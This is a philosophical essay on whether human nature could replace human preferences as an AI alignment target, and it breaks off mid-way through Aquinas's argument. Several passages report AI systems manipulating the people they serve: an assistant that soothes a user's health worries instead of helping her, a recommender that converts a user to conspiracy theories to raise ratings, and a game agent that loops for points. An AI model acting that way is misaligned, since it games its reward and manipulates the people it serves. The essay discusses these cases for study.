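# Human Nature as a Standard for What AI Should Provide

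## The proposal and the meanings of human nature

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or in ways that are good for them. Much of it is technical, but some of it concerns the choice of a system's target, which is what the system should bring about or provide. Until somebody specifies the target, nobody can check whether the system does what it should. Designers currently base the target mostly on human preferences, meaning what people want, as shown by their choices or words. To train a chatbot, for instance, a company collects people's judgments about which of two answers is better, fits a statistical model to those judgments, and rewards the chatbot for answers that the model scores highly.

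Some writers propose that AI should instead give people what human nature requires. They argue that humans are a particular kind of animal, with needs and ways of living that belong to them as humans. Humans need food, sleep and company, and they play, make friends and bring up children. On this view, a system that provided for these "natural needs and behaviors" would do people good whether or not they had asked for it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes a related call for AI that actively supports human flourishing as well as preventing harm. A more biological version of the proposal equates human values with whatever evolution built into people.

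The proposal is appealing mainly because preferences have serious faults as a target. But it is also vague, because philosophers and biologists have used "human nature" in at least eight senses. These give conflicting answers even to a simple question, such as whether it is natural for adults to drink milk.

### Possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things with which a system could align:

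- instructions: it does what the person tells it to do
- expressed intentions: it does what the person means
- revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer
- informed preferences: it does what the person would want if they were rational and informed
- interests, or well-being: it does what is objectively best for the person
- values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that

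Instructions taken literally can go wrong, as King Midas's wish did. Gabriel's modern example is a program that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by looping in circles without finishing the race. Intentions are a better standard, but people can intend foolish or harmful things, and a very fast system will meet situations about which its user has formed no intention. Relying on informed preferences removes mistakes of fact and reasoning but not bad ends, since on David Hume's view of reason a fully informed and perfectly logical person can still want to hurt himself or somebody else.

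Using interests as the standard addresses that problem by appealing to what is good for the person. Gabriel mentions health, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and he thinks disagreement about them is fairly narrow. But stealing can be in a person's interest, and a list of interests does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether animals and future people count. He therefore favours values, in the form of principles that can combine some deference to the user with objective limits. This leaves open which principles to use and who picks them.

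Human nature is not on Gabriel's list. It fits best under interests, which he explains in terms of fulfilling human needs and supporting flourishing. Human nature would then determine what those needs are. A natural-law philosopher, who thinks human nature grounds moral duties, would put it under values instead. Someone who thinks of human nature as a set of evolved drives is close to describing a deep layer of preferences. The proposal changes a good deal depending on which of these meanings its supporters have in mind.

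### The trouble with preferences

Some problems with preferences would exist without AI. People want things that harm them because they don't know the consequences, are addicted, or discount the future steeply. They also have wishes about how other people should live, some of them malicious. Gabriel also draws on the economist Amartya Sen's point that preferences adapt to deprivation. A person who has had few opportunities may accept this and ask for little. A system that gave people what they ask for would then give the least to people in this position.

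Choices alone also do not reveal what somebody wants, because any stretch of behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions (rules that score outcomes). Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and doubt that there is a single preference to find. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which can conflict at the same time. Someone who orders a second dessert but also wants to be a person who keeps to a diet has revealed the short-term want but not the commitment tied to identity.

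The fault specific to AI is that the system can change the preferences it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If designers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may work more reliably than encouraging good habits. The assistant would then soothe her worries, and Alice would end up eating badly and feeling fine about it. By her final preferences, the assistant would have done well.

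In their second example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure −100 because he initially dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure +100. Over H steps, constant exposure adds up to −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), which is positive when H exceeds 2. Carroll and colleagues show that for any such H, a system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step does best by converting him.

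The obvious fix is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences, and this works if he starts out uninterested. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, even though he would recover if the system left him alone. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either permits influence that looks wrong or is so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour in many settings.

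In this example, Carroll and colleagues label Bob's unconverted state "natural" and his converted state "influenced", and most readers will feel that natural Bob's preferences deserve more weight. But Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. The numbers could have been identical if the system had got Bob to enjoy exercise. So we can't tell from the numbers whether the system has corrupted Bob or educated him. Telling the two apart requires a standard from outside his preferences, and one candidate is what is good for humans as such.

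There is experimental evidence that AI systems change people's preferences, though less dramatically than in Bob's case. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to talk for five minutes about an emotional experience with either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose AI for future conversations of this kind, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Most of this gap seems to come from people shifting toward humans after talking to one, since between 63% and 70% of participants in these experiments had picked the AI at the outset. A separate 28-day study with OpenAI (981 participants) found a drift toward AI and away from humans, but only when the daily conversations turned personal.

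Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied values, which psychologists usually expect to change over years. They asked 200 US adults to advise somebody facing a real dilemma. Most first discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under a prompt that named no values and forbade recommendations; a control group read fixed AI-written considerations. Relative to the control group, the conversations moved people's reported priorities toward their own advancement and interests and away from their ties to others, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, so one such chat probably does no lasting damage. But if a system measures its users' values at the end of a conversation, the result will partly reflect the conversation's effect on them.

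*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that informed preferences can account for part of this. If Alice's wishes change because she has learned something, a system can aim at what she would want once she knew it. But if they change through drift, a deliberate decision to become a different sort of person, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment, her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones, so informed preference gives no way to choose between them.

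None of this shows that human nature is the right replacement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards that fit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the affected people have agreed on. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes competence as the objective, with a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop over time. Human nature has to be a better standard than these alternatives, as well as better than raw preference.

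### Four requirements for a target

The failures of preferences suggest what any substitute has to achieve.

1. It must have definite content. Two competent people who apply it to the same case should be able to agree on whether the system has met it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar demand, treating alignment as a property that a system has relative to a specified target, one that people could in principle test.
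2. It must give a reason to provide the thing. That people are a certain way, or do a certain thing, is a fact, and Gabriel insists that facts of this kind do not by themselves show what anyone ought to do.
3. It must fit everyone the system serves. People differ in body, temperament and culture, and they hold contrasting beliefs about value that are each reasonable.
4. It must not be something the AI can satisfy by changing people. Otherwise the system has Alice's assistant's way out.

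Preferences do quite well on fit, since every user supplies their own, but badly on the danger of changing people. A standard based on human nature is supposed to do the reverse. An assistant can talk a lonely man out of wanting company, but if he needs company by nature, it cannot talk him out of needing it. However, somebody other than the man has to determine what he needs, which makes content and fit harder to achieve. How much harder, and whether an assistant really cannot change what people need, depends on what "human nature" means.

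### Five traditional senses

Roughley's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Human Nature*, distinguishes five things that the phrase has traditionally conveyed. The old slogan that humans are rational animals can illustrate all five.

"Human nature" can mean what is left when one takes away everything that comes from culture, upbringing and deliberate action. In this contrastive sense, rationality is natural if people would have it without being taught. The term can also mean an inner blueprint that drives development, as an acorn contains the makings of an oak. In this sense, rationality is natural if something in the infant leads to reasoning. Human nature can also mean the mature form toward which development tends, in this case the reasoning adult. It can mean the form that a human ought to reach, so that an adult who does not reason well has fallen short of a standard. Last,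 it can mean a criterion of species membership, by which all and only beings that are rational in the right way are human.

Aristotle connected the blueprint, the mature form and the standard through his theory that natural things have ends. He held that a living thing's end is its fully developed form, and that it should achieve this form. Without that theory, the three are no longer connected, and a child may be disposed to develop in a way that is not good. According to Roughley, the membership criterion comes from medieval misreadings of Aristotle, who can hardly have made deliberation a condition of being human, since he counted slaves as human but denied that they could deliberate.

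Supporters of human nature as a target for AI need the term to mean a standard, because only that sense directly concerns what ought to happen. But their evidence usually concerns what people are like without culture, or how they develop. This mismatch is easy to miss because "human nature" can mean any of these things.

### Hull's objection and Machery's reply

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued on Darwinian grounds that there is no such thing as human nature, and Roughley sets out the argument at length. Anything whose atoms have 79 protons is gold, wherever and whenever it forms, but a species is part of a family tree, and an organism belongs to it only through the right relations of descent. A perfect copy of a human that arose independently on another planet would therefore not be a member of our species.

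No inner feature can serve as the essence either. Some people lack legs, certain organs, or the capacity for language, and all of them are biologically human. Evolution depends on variation, so even if every human alive happened to share some trait, mutation and recombination could change that in the next generation. The trait would probably not be exclusive to humans either, because related species inherit the same genes and unrelated ones evolve similar features. Roughly, someone is human because they have human parents.

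This rules out human nature as an inner criterion of membership. That criterion would be no use as a target anyway, since knowing that a user has human parents does not help determine what a system should provide. Evolutionary biology weakens the other senses less directly. Another philosopher of biology, Elliott Sober, pointed out that the idea of a natural state, which every member of a species reaches unless something interferes, has no place in evolutionary theory. Anyone who calls one adult form the proper one and the rest deviations therefore needs reasons from outside evolutionary biology, though such reasons may exist.

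Edouard Machery replied to the objection by weakening the concept of human nature. He defines it as the set of traits that are common among humans and that people have because of evolution rather than social learning. These traits need not be universal, unique to humans or essential. This is the statistical sense of human nature, and it is consistent with everything Hull said about species. It would include much of what psychologists study.

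One difficulty with this account is that evolution and learning are hard to separate, because human populations have long learned in surroundings that earlier generations had reshaped. Another is deciding which humans to count. *Homo sapiens* goes back about 150,000 years, but behavioural modernity (symbols, complex tools, coordinated hunting) may have been complete only 50,000 years ago, so a trait nearly everyone has now may have been absent for most of the species' history. Machery accepts that human nature changes. His example is dark skin, which he says stopped being part of it when skin colour became variable, perhaps 7,000 years ago.

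This last concession is awkward for an AI target. *Positive Alignment* puts the number of people using standalone AI systems at more than a billion a month. Systems used that widely could change which traits are common, as the assistant changed Alice. If enough people stopped seeking each other's company, sociability would no longer be typical, and a target built on typical traits would no longer include it.

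### Two more scientific senses

Evolutionary psychologists such as John Tooby and Leda Cosmides mean something more specific by human nature: a set of mental adaptations, which they think develop from genetic programmes that all humans share. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors to reproduce. AI cannot change which of our existing traits are adaptations, because that depends on the past, so this sense avoids a weakness of the statistical one. But it is less promising as a reason to provide anything, because a trait that helped someone's ancestors to have children is not obviously good for that person now.

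Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz take nearly the opposite view. They equate human nature, in the sense of what explains how people are, with the entire developmental system: genes, the mechanisms that regulate them, and the physical and social environment in which people grow up. On this view, human development has no goal, and human nature can differ radically from one time to another. This may well be the most accurate of the proposals as biology, but it is nearly useless as a target for AI. The AI systems children grow up with would be part of human nature, so a system could meet the standard by helping to change human nature.

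### Adult milk digestion

These senses of human nature differ widely when applied to drinking milk, a subject where the science is good. Infants produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. In most mammals, its activity falls to 5–10% of the starting level between weaning and adulthood. Some people keep producing lactase for life, which biologists call lactase persistence.

About two-thirds of adults worldwide lose lactase, according to both *The Diverse Forms of Lactose Intolerance* and *Genetics of Lactose Intolerance* (Anguita-Ruiz, Aguilera and Gil, 2020). The first paper gives a range from under 5% to almost 100% between populations. *Milk for everyone?*, an article on dietary advice in northern Argentina, reports 5–15% in northern Europe and 90–100% in East Asia. The global figure is approximate. The editors of *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* withdrew a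 widely quoted 2017 estimate in *Retraction-Country, regional, and global estimates for lactose malabsorption in adults* (2025). According to the notice, the numbers for many countries came at least partly from studies that did not represent the general population or were otherwise ineligible.

Is it natural, then, for an adult to digest milk?

The ability to digest lactose in adulthood is not part of human nature if human nature is whatever is typical of the species, because most adults lack it. It is part of human nature if the population in question is northern Europe. Machery's treatment of skin colour suggests that neither having the ability nor lacking it is part of human nature any longer, since people now vary.

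If human nature is what remains without culture, the contrastive sense, then the history of lactase persistence suggests it is probably not part of human nature. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) report in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that the main European variant was very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe, and that persistence is unlikely to have been an advantage without a supply of fresh milk. People had to keep herds before the variant could spread. But nobody learns to make lactase, so in any living person the ability is as free of culture as eye colour, and by the same definition it counts as part of that person's nature.

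Defining human nature by adaptation favours milk. *Precision nutrition across climates* describes lactase persistence, the ability to digest lactose in adulthood, as among the most strongly selected traits in recent human evolution. However, *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, which drew on about 8,000 present-day and ancient South Asian genomes, found that ancestry rather than local selection explains most of the variation in South Asia, except in two herding peoples, the Toda and the Gujjar. Lactase persistence also doesn't count as part of human nature if, as Tooby and Cosmides argue, human nature consists of adaptations everyone shares.

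In the blueprint sense, the answer differs between people. In Europe, lactase persistence comes mainly from a change to one DNA letter, about 14,000 letters from the lactase gene. The change prevents the gene's usual shutdown after weaning, and one copy is enough. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports that 71–79.8% of people in Germany and Austria carry it, and that other variants nearby are associated with persistence in Arab and African populations. So several blueprints lead to two mature forms, adults with lactase and adults without, and nothing in either course of development marks it as the correct one.

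Researchers who address what an adult's body ought to do disagree openly. *The Diverse Forms of Lactose Intolerance* calls the loss of lactase a disorder, while *Terrestrial Animal Source Foods and Health Outcomes* calls it "not a disease, but a normal variant in human metabolism". *Milk for everyone?* objects to presenting lactase persistence as the normal condition. A health assistant built on the disorder view would treat most of the world's adults as having a disorder.

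Griffiths and Stotz's developmental sense widens the question from the enzyme to the whole way of life, which mostly removes the obstacle. Curtis (2023), in *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection*, points out that most people without lactase persistence can drink milk freely. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* adds that making cheese or yogurt removes much of the lactose, and Central Asian herders consume large amounts of dairy without the gene. Species membership has no bearing on milk, since adults with and without lactase are equally human.

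This counts against the unqualified proposal, which has to meet the requirement of definite content. "Provide what human nature requires" has several senses, and a designer who adopts it still has to choose one, because the word "nature" doesn't settle which. Several of the senses are definite once chosen, but milk is an easy case. Biologists know the enzyme and much of the genetics, and an assistant can ask whether milk upsets the user's stomach.

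### Three test cases

Three harder cases put the remaining requirements under strain.

A man lives in a city full of cheap sweets, and his strong taste for sugar is ruining his health. The taste is common and very plausibly an adaptation from times when sweet food was scarce. If AI should serve natural tendencies, does it have a reason to serve this one?

A woman lives alone, sees few people and is content. She is healthy, well informed and under no pressure from anyone. Humans are by most accounts social animals, which raises the question of whether a target that fits humans in general also fits her.

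A lonely user asks for a chatbot that will be his friend or partner. It may relieve a need as natural as any other, but it may also make him less inclined to look for human company. In that case, the system would have dealt with his loneliness partly by changing him.

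## Whether facts about nature can show what ought to be provided

The man whose taste for sugar is ruining his health shows why a target has to come with a reason. His taste is as natural as thirst, so anyone who wants AI to provide what is natural needs an argument that covers water and leaves out the sweets, or else has to accept both. Written out, the argument for the proposal might go like this:

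1. Humans naturally need or do X.
2. What is natural to humans is good for them.
3. AI should provide what is good for humans.
4. So AI should provide X.

The fourth line follows from the first three if "natural" keeps the same meaning throughout. It often doesn't, because the evidence for the first line is usually descriptive, while the second line is most believable when "natural" means a standard. The first line also doesn't distinguish needs from behaviours. Scientists can investigate both the human need for sleep and the human tendency to hold grudges, but only the need looks like a reason to provide anything.

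The third line needs qualifying, though it seems harmless. Friendship is good for a lonely man, but perhaps only if it comes from a person. In that case, an AI can help him look for it but cannot supply it. The contented woman who lives alone may be entitled to refuse something that would be good for her. What benefits one person can also harm another, which is partly why Gabriel thought interests alone were not enough.

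Most of the dispute is about whether what is natural to humans is good for them. Critics tend to dismiss the idea as "the naturalistic fallacy", a label for three separate objections. David Hume's is about whether claims about what ought to be follow from claims about what is. G. E. Moore's is about the meaning of "good". The third is that many natural things are bad, so an appeal to nature rests on a false generalisation.

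### Hume's gap

Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the change. Philosophers usually take him to mean that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, though they disagree about whether his claim was that strong.

The four-line argument does not break this rule, because its third line already contains a "should". An argument that went straight from "humans need company" to "AI should provide company" would break it. So Hume's point doesn't refute the proposal, but it does mean that evidence about human nature, however good, cannot establish the proposal on its own. Supporters also have to include a value among their premises and defend it.

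Not everyone accepts that there is a gap between facts and what ought to be. *Grammar and Function* (Nieswandt, 2018) sets out one of the British logician Peter Geach's counterexamples. Someone thinks that pickpockets should go to prison but that people who manipulate the prime rate should only be fined. The premise that everyone who manipulates the prime rate is a pickpocket is false but purely factual, and it entails that the manipulators should go to prison if pickpockets should.

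The inference is valid, but its conclusion is conditional, so a reader who thinks that nobody should go to prison can accept it without concluding that anyone should. In the same way, "humans need sleep" entails "if AI should provide for whatever humans need, it should provide for sleep". Supporters of the proposal would still have to defend the claim that AI should provide for whatever humans need.

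### Moore's open question

They might hope to avoid defending the second line by defining "good for humans" as "natural to humans", which would make the line true by definition.

Moore (1903) argued against definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica*. However "good" is defined, he said, people can still sensibly ask whether the thing that fits the definition is good. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", then asking whether it is good to desire to desire something would be an empty question, or else a baffling one about desiring to desire to desire to desire it. Yet people understand the question at once. Similarly, people can ask whether pleasure is good without misunderstanding the word "good", whereas anyone who asks whether bachelors are unmarried has not grasped the word "bachelor". Moore concluded that "good" names a simple, indefinable property, and he called attempts to define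 it by a natural property the naturalistic fallacy.

In the book's second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore applied this to the advice to live naturally, and found that "natural" there usually means either "normal" or "necessary". Health is the best case for treating the normal as good, since a scientist can define it as the normal state of an organism and nearly everybody thinks it good. But Socrates and Shakespeare were not normal, and some books of Moore's time used a supposed proof that genius is a disease to suggest that nobody should encourage it. Although Moore was willing to grant that health is good, he objected that people treat this as obvious because the everyday word "health" already includes approval, which the scientific definition does not.

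His remarks on "necessary" apply more directly to the idea of giving people what human nature requires. A thing is necessary only for some end, and facts about nature don't settle which end matters. He asked why what is necessary to stay alive should be better than what is necessary to study metaphysics, since life might be worth living only because it lets us study metaphysics. Few people will agree with that suggestion, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Humans require different things to survive, to have children, to stay healthy and to live well, so a claim about what they require is incomplete until it specifies the end.

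### Mill's dilemma

Hume and Moore have no objection to someone who says openly, as a claim about the world, that natural things are good, but John Stuart Mill objected in his essay *On Nature*, published in 1874. He distinguished two main senses of "nature" and argued that the advice to follow nature fails in both.

In the wide sense, nature is everything that exists and happens, including everything people do. Swallowing poison follows the laws of nature just as eating does. Telling people to follow nature in this sense is empty, because they cannot do anything else. In the narrow sense, nature is what happens without deliberate human action. Following it would rule out digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes, since people do all of these to improve on what would otherwise happen. Mill added that nature, in this sense, kills everyone, often after long torture, and does to people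 nearly everything else for which they hang and imprison one another.

A defender can reply that only some parts of nature are a guide. Mill asked which parts, and thought people pick whichever ones support the conclusion they already wanted. He considered it safe to select only the parts that promote the general good, but anyone who selects this way is already using the general good as the standard, so appealing to nature adds nothing.

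Mill's dilemma is a weaker objection to a standard based on needs than to one based on behaviours. Mill admitted that his two senses of "nature" did not exhaust the word, and he began from a third, the nature of a particular thing, meaning its powers and properties. He gave it as a law of nature that animals need air and food. The objection about ploughing does not count against such a need, because ploughing is an artificial way of meeting it. The dilemma still applies to "natural behaviours". If the term covers all human behaviour, it excludes nothing, and if it covers only what people do untaught, it leaves out reading and most of medicine.

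Mill proposed that people should study nature instead of following it. Someone crossing a narrow bridge, for example, benefits from paying attention to the laws of balance. An AI system could likewise study what helps and harms humans, and it would serve them badly if it didn't. But a torturer would find the same knowledge useful, so the system's purposes would have to come from something other than that knowledge.

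Mill also claimed that nearly every virtue is a victory over instinct, such as courage over fear or cleanliness over a liking for dirt. His evidence for this is poor, mostly Victorian generalisations about "savages" and the lower classes, but the dilemma does not depend on this claim.

### Water and H2O

The standard reply to Moore is that two terms can differ in meaning and still name the same property. Someone who understands the word "water" can still wonder whether water is H2O, so the question is open in Moore's sense even though water is H2O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property, and thought that what is true of one is true of the other. If the two can differ, his argument shows at most that "good" is not a synonym for a scientific term. That leaves room for moral naturalism,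 the view that moral facts are open to "(broadly) scientific methods", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* puts it.

Richard Boyd and David Brink developed the comparison into a theory that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use the word, as H2O regulates how they use "water". In an MIT term paper, Muñoz sets out the best-known objection, from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. Suppose that pleasure regulates our word "good", while on a twin planet beauty regulates a word that sounds the same. An Earthling says that only pleasure is good, and her twin denies it. They seem to disagree, but if the causal theory is right, they are talking about different things. Janice Dowell has answered that the impression of disagreement carries no weight as evidence, so the objection is not decisive.

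A deeper problem is explaining the role that ethical concepts play in deciding what to do. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that naturalists find this role hard to explain and that the most influential modern defences of Moore draw on it. A chemist who shows that a liquid is H2O has settled whether it is water, but if a scientist showed that some property regulates how people use the word "good", they would apparently still have to decide whether to pursue it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) extends the point to someone who visits the twin planet and knows everything about goodness and its counterpart there, but still has to choose which of the two to consult. *A Defense of the Autonomy of Ethics* (2020) also builds on Moore to argue that water is the wrong model for value.

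Even if the comparison with water succeeds, it gives little support to the proposal about AI. It would show that goodness could be a natural property, but not which one. Chemists had to find out what water was made of, and nobody has done the corresponding work to show that goodness is whatever is normal or evolved in humans. The example of the man with the sweets is some evidence against that claim.

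### Good knives and good burglars

Geach's 1956 paper "Good and Evil", which Nieswandt explains, argues against the assumption that "good" stands for a single property. The argument starts from grammar. A red car is a car and is red, but a small flea is small only for a flea. Geach held that "good" behaves like "small". A thing is good as a knife or as a teacher, and the kind of thing it is supplies the standard. A knife that cuts well and keeps its edge is a good knife, and there is no further open question about its value of the kind Moore described.

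If "human being" is also a kind with its own standard, then facts about humans could settle in much the same way whether someone is a good human. Geach did not work this out in the paper, but Philippa Foot later built a theory of natural goodness along these lines.

There are two difficulties in using this standard to decide what AI should provide. First, a standard does not always come with a reason to help anyone meet it. Geach himself noted that people can call someone a good burglar. Bess may be an excellent one if she is quiet, quick and unscrupulous, but that is not a reason to help her burgle. Second, being a good human is different from having what is good for a human. A sharp edge makes a knife a good knife but does not benefit the knife. An AI system is supposed to benefit people, so a supporter of Geach would also need to show that people benefit from being good examples of their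 kind.

### Stating the bridge premise openly

A more direct approach is to state a value premise and argue for it. A bridge premise, which connects a fact about nature with a claim about what someone ought to do, can be less crude than "what is natural is good". For example, one such premise is that there is a strong reason to prevent serious harm to people when doing so requires little sacrifice. Going without sleep seriously harms humans, so there is a strong reason to protect their sleep when this requires little sacrifice. Hume's gap is not an obstacle, because the argument already includes a value premise, and Moore's objection does not apply, because the argument does not define "good". An opponent has to explain what is wrong with preventing serious harm. Theories of need rely on premises of this kind.

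The premise no longer depends on whether a need is natural. Sleep matters here because people suffer without it, and it would matter just as much if they had acquired the need last year from a drug. Facts about human nature then serve as evidence of what harms people, which is a more modest role than the proposal gave them. An advantage of the premise is that it gives no reason to supply the sugar, which does harm.

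Someone who wants naturalness itself to count could use it as a rule of thumb. Human bodies evolved under certain conditions, so departing from those conditions is risky until somebody has tested the change. This is reasonable advice about a new diet, but it is advice about risk, so test results should replace it once they are available.

### The engineering reply

Many engineers would find all this irrelevant. A kettle's specification describes what the kettle has to do, and the designer doesn't have to prove that tea is good. These engineers would ask why an AI system's specification should be different.

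*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a definition of "human values" for AI systems that are already close enough to alignment to want to learn what humans value. It defines them as the set of evolved adaptations that humans have about outcomes, which include liking flowers, temperatures around 75°F, truth and honesty. The author also counts fairness as evolved, though Mill thought it artificial, because researchers have documented it in several social primates. The author says that evolutionary moral psychology "ducks" Hume's problem because it only describes and predicts moral intuitions. When the essay uses "should", it usually means that humans tend to judge that way, and sometimes, in what the author calls the engineering design sense, that the customers will be happier.

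This approach avoids Hume's objection because it does not derive an "ought" from an "is", and Moore's because it does not define "good". People who disagree about whether moral truths exist can work on the same specification. The description is firm in some cases, since humans overwhelmingly agree that AI should not kill everyone, but looser in others. Evolved intuitions rank only some outcomes, so many different complete rankings fit them. The author also grants that much of the present field consists of plausible hypotheses that are easier to propose than to test.

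However, the engineering "should" is conditional on an aim. A poisoner who finds his victim alive can correctly conclude that he ought to have used more poison. Designers who adopt a specification supply the "ought" by choosing it, and others can ask why they chose it. Revealed preferences and referendum results are also facts that a designer could write into a specification, and nothing in a description of evolved adaptations makes it a better choice than these. Dale and Saad (2024) point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that being comparatively easy to measure and formalise does not make a target correct. They think the choice may be harmless for a personal assistant that can affect only its own user, but it is not harmless for a system that could shape humanity's whole future.

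The missing defence matters in hard cases. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* considers a case where AI systems ask what to do about people who love sugar and fat and get diabetes and heart attacks, and says that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer this question". The essay then falls back on something close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. That is a version of informed preference, which human nature was supposed to replace. The essay also argues that the habit of overriding harmful instincts is itself an evolved adaptation. This may be true, but it means that one adaptation opposes another, and somebody still has to decide which one people should follow.

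Something similar happened in the comments below the essay, where critics objected that human values include ambition and dominance, which would be dangerous in an AI, and that evolved values favour one's own tribe. The author replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, "tribe" should now mean roughly the species. This is sensible, but it gives a reason to override an evolved tendency, and that reason relies on the judgement that extinction would be terrible. Almost everyone shares that judgement, but a designer who relies on it is still using a bridge premise and might as well state it.

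### Evolutionary debunking

Designers might justify using human nature as a standard on the grounds that evolved human values are a decent guide to what really matters. Evolutionary debunking arguments attack this reasoning. In *Moral Knowledge*, Nuccetelli observes that evolutionary theorists can now claim that their challenge needs neither a naturalistic definition of an ethical concept nor an inference from "is" to "ought". Designers who rebut Hume's and Moore's objections therefore still need to address the debunking arguments.

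Dale and Saad explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. Debunkers think natural selection has affected our values in roughly the way the pill affected that belief. In Sharon Street's 2006 version, selection strongly shaped what humans value, and there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped anyone reproduce. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants whether or not children matter. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched the truth.

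Whether an AI system aligned with those values inherits the fault depends on why the designers chose them. If the aim is just to match whatever humans value, the description of those values is as accurate as before and the system can still match them, but the designers lose their reason for thinking the aim worthwhile. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer whose values are correct but whose evidence misleadingly indicates that evolution has debunked them all. It still seems wrong for her to build those values into the system. She cannot avoid the problem by telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because her judgement that it should do so is another value with the same history.

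Street's argument is a particular problem for a target based on human nature. Supporters of such a target may cite a value's evolutionary origin as a reason to trust it, while Street treats that origin as a reason for suspicion. Claims about bodily needs are less vulnerable, because physiologists can check that people die without water, and no argument about moral belief affects that result. But the judgement that it is bad when people die is as open to debunking as any other value judgement.

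One reply to the debunking argument is that it would also undermine our other beliefs, since selection shaped the faculties behind those too. Debunkers can answer that true beliefs about lions helped people survive, while it is less clear that true beliefs about justice did. David Enoch has developed a second reply, in which a third factor explains why people's values match the moral truth. If survival is at least somewhat good, and selection made people value it, then their values will be roughly right even if selection did not track moral truth at all. A thorough debunker will not grant that survival is good, but people who already accept this on other grounds can reasonably be satisfied with the reply.

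Street's own response was constructivism, the view that moral facts depend on the attitudes of the people who make moral judgements. On this view, there is no independent truth for our values to miss, and creatures with a different evolutionary history would have had different moral facts. This reply best suits anyone who wants to base a target on human nature, but it does not protect every value humans have. Dale and Saad give the example of a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. On a typical constructivist view, that belief is false if it would not survive reflection on full information, including how it evolved.

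Dale and Saad consider arguments against all values at once to be the least plausible kind, partly because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. Narrower arguments, such as those against retribution or against favouring our own species, are harder to dismiss. They would remove only some values from the target, but it is hard to know where to stop. Dale and Saad warn that an AI that had learned to discount tribal bias might also discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family, which are among the first things most people would list as natural human goods.

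They would therefore have AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, and would let humans correct the systems. They tentatively propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when its members largely agree. To test this, they suggest giving three differently tuned copies of GPT-4 fabricated evidence that the badness of early death is an evolutionary illusion, then asking them to vote on whether to kill one imaginary person for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing. The design assumes that wrongly doing nothing is safer than wrongly acting, which they acknowledge is false in settings such as motorway driving. It is also false for a system whose job is to feed or look after people, because those people come to harm if the system does nothing.

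## Natural law and natural goodness

Hume's gap between facts and values exists only if someone can describe a thing fully without mentioning what is good for it. Traditional natural-law philosophers deny that anyone can do this for a living thing. On their view, an oak has ends, such as putting down roots and making acorns, and anyone who knows what an oak is knows that rotten roots are bad for it. They hold that humans also have ends, which show what people ought to pursue. Most versions of this view go back to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who combined Aristotle's philosophy with Christian doctrine.

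### From inclinations to precepts

Aquinas gave the argument in *The Natural Law*, question 94 of part I-II of his *Summa Theologiae*. In the second article he considers whether natural law contains one precept or many. His answer has roughly six steps:

1. Theoretical reasoning starts from principles that nobody can prove, such as the principle that one may not affirm and deny the same thing at once. Practical reasoning, which is about what to do, also needs unprovable starting points.
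2. Everyone who acts has some end in view and treats that end as good.
3. The first precept is therefore that people ought to do and pursue good and avoid evil.
4. Whatever reason naturally grasps as a human good falls under this precept.
5. Reason naturally grasps as good whatever humans have a natural inclination toward.
6. Natural inclinations come in an order, and the other precepts follow the same order.

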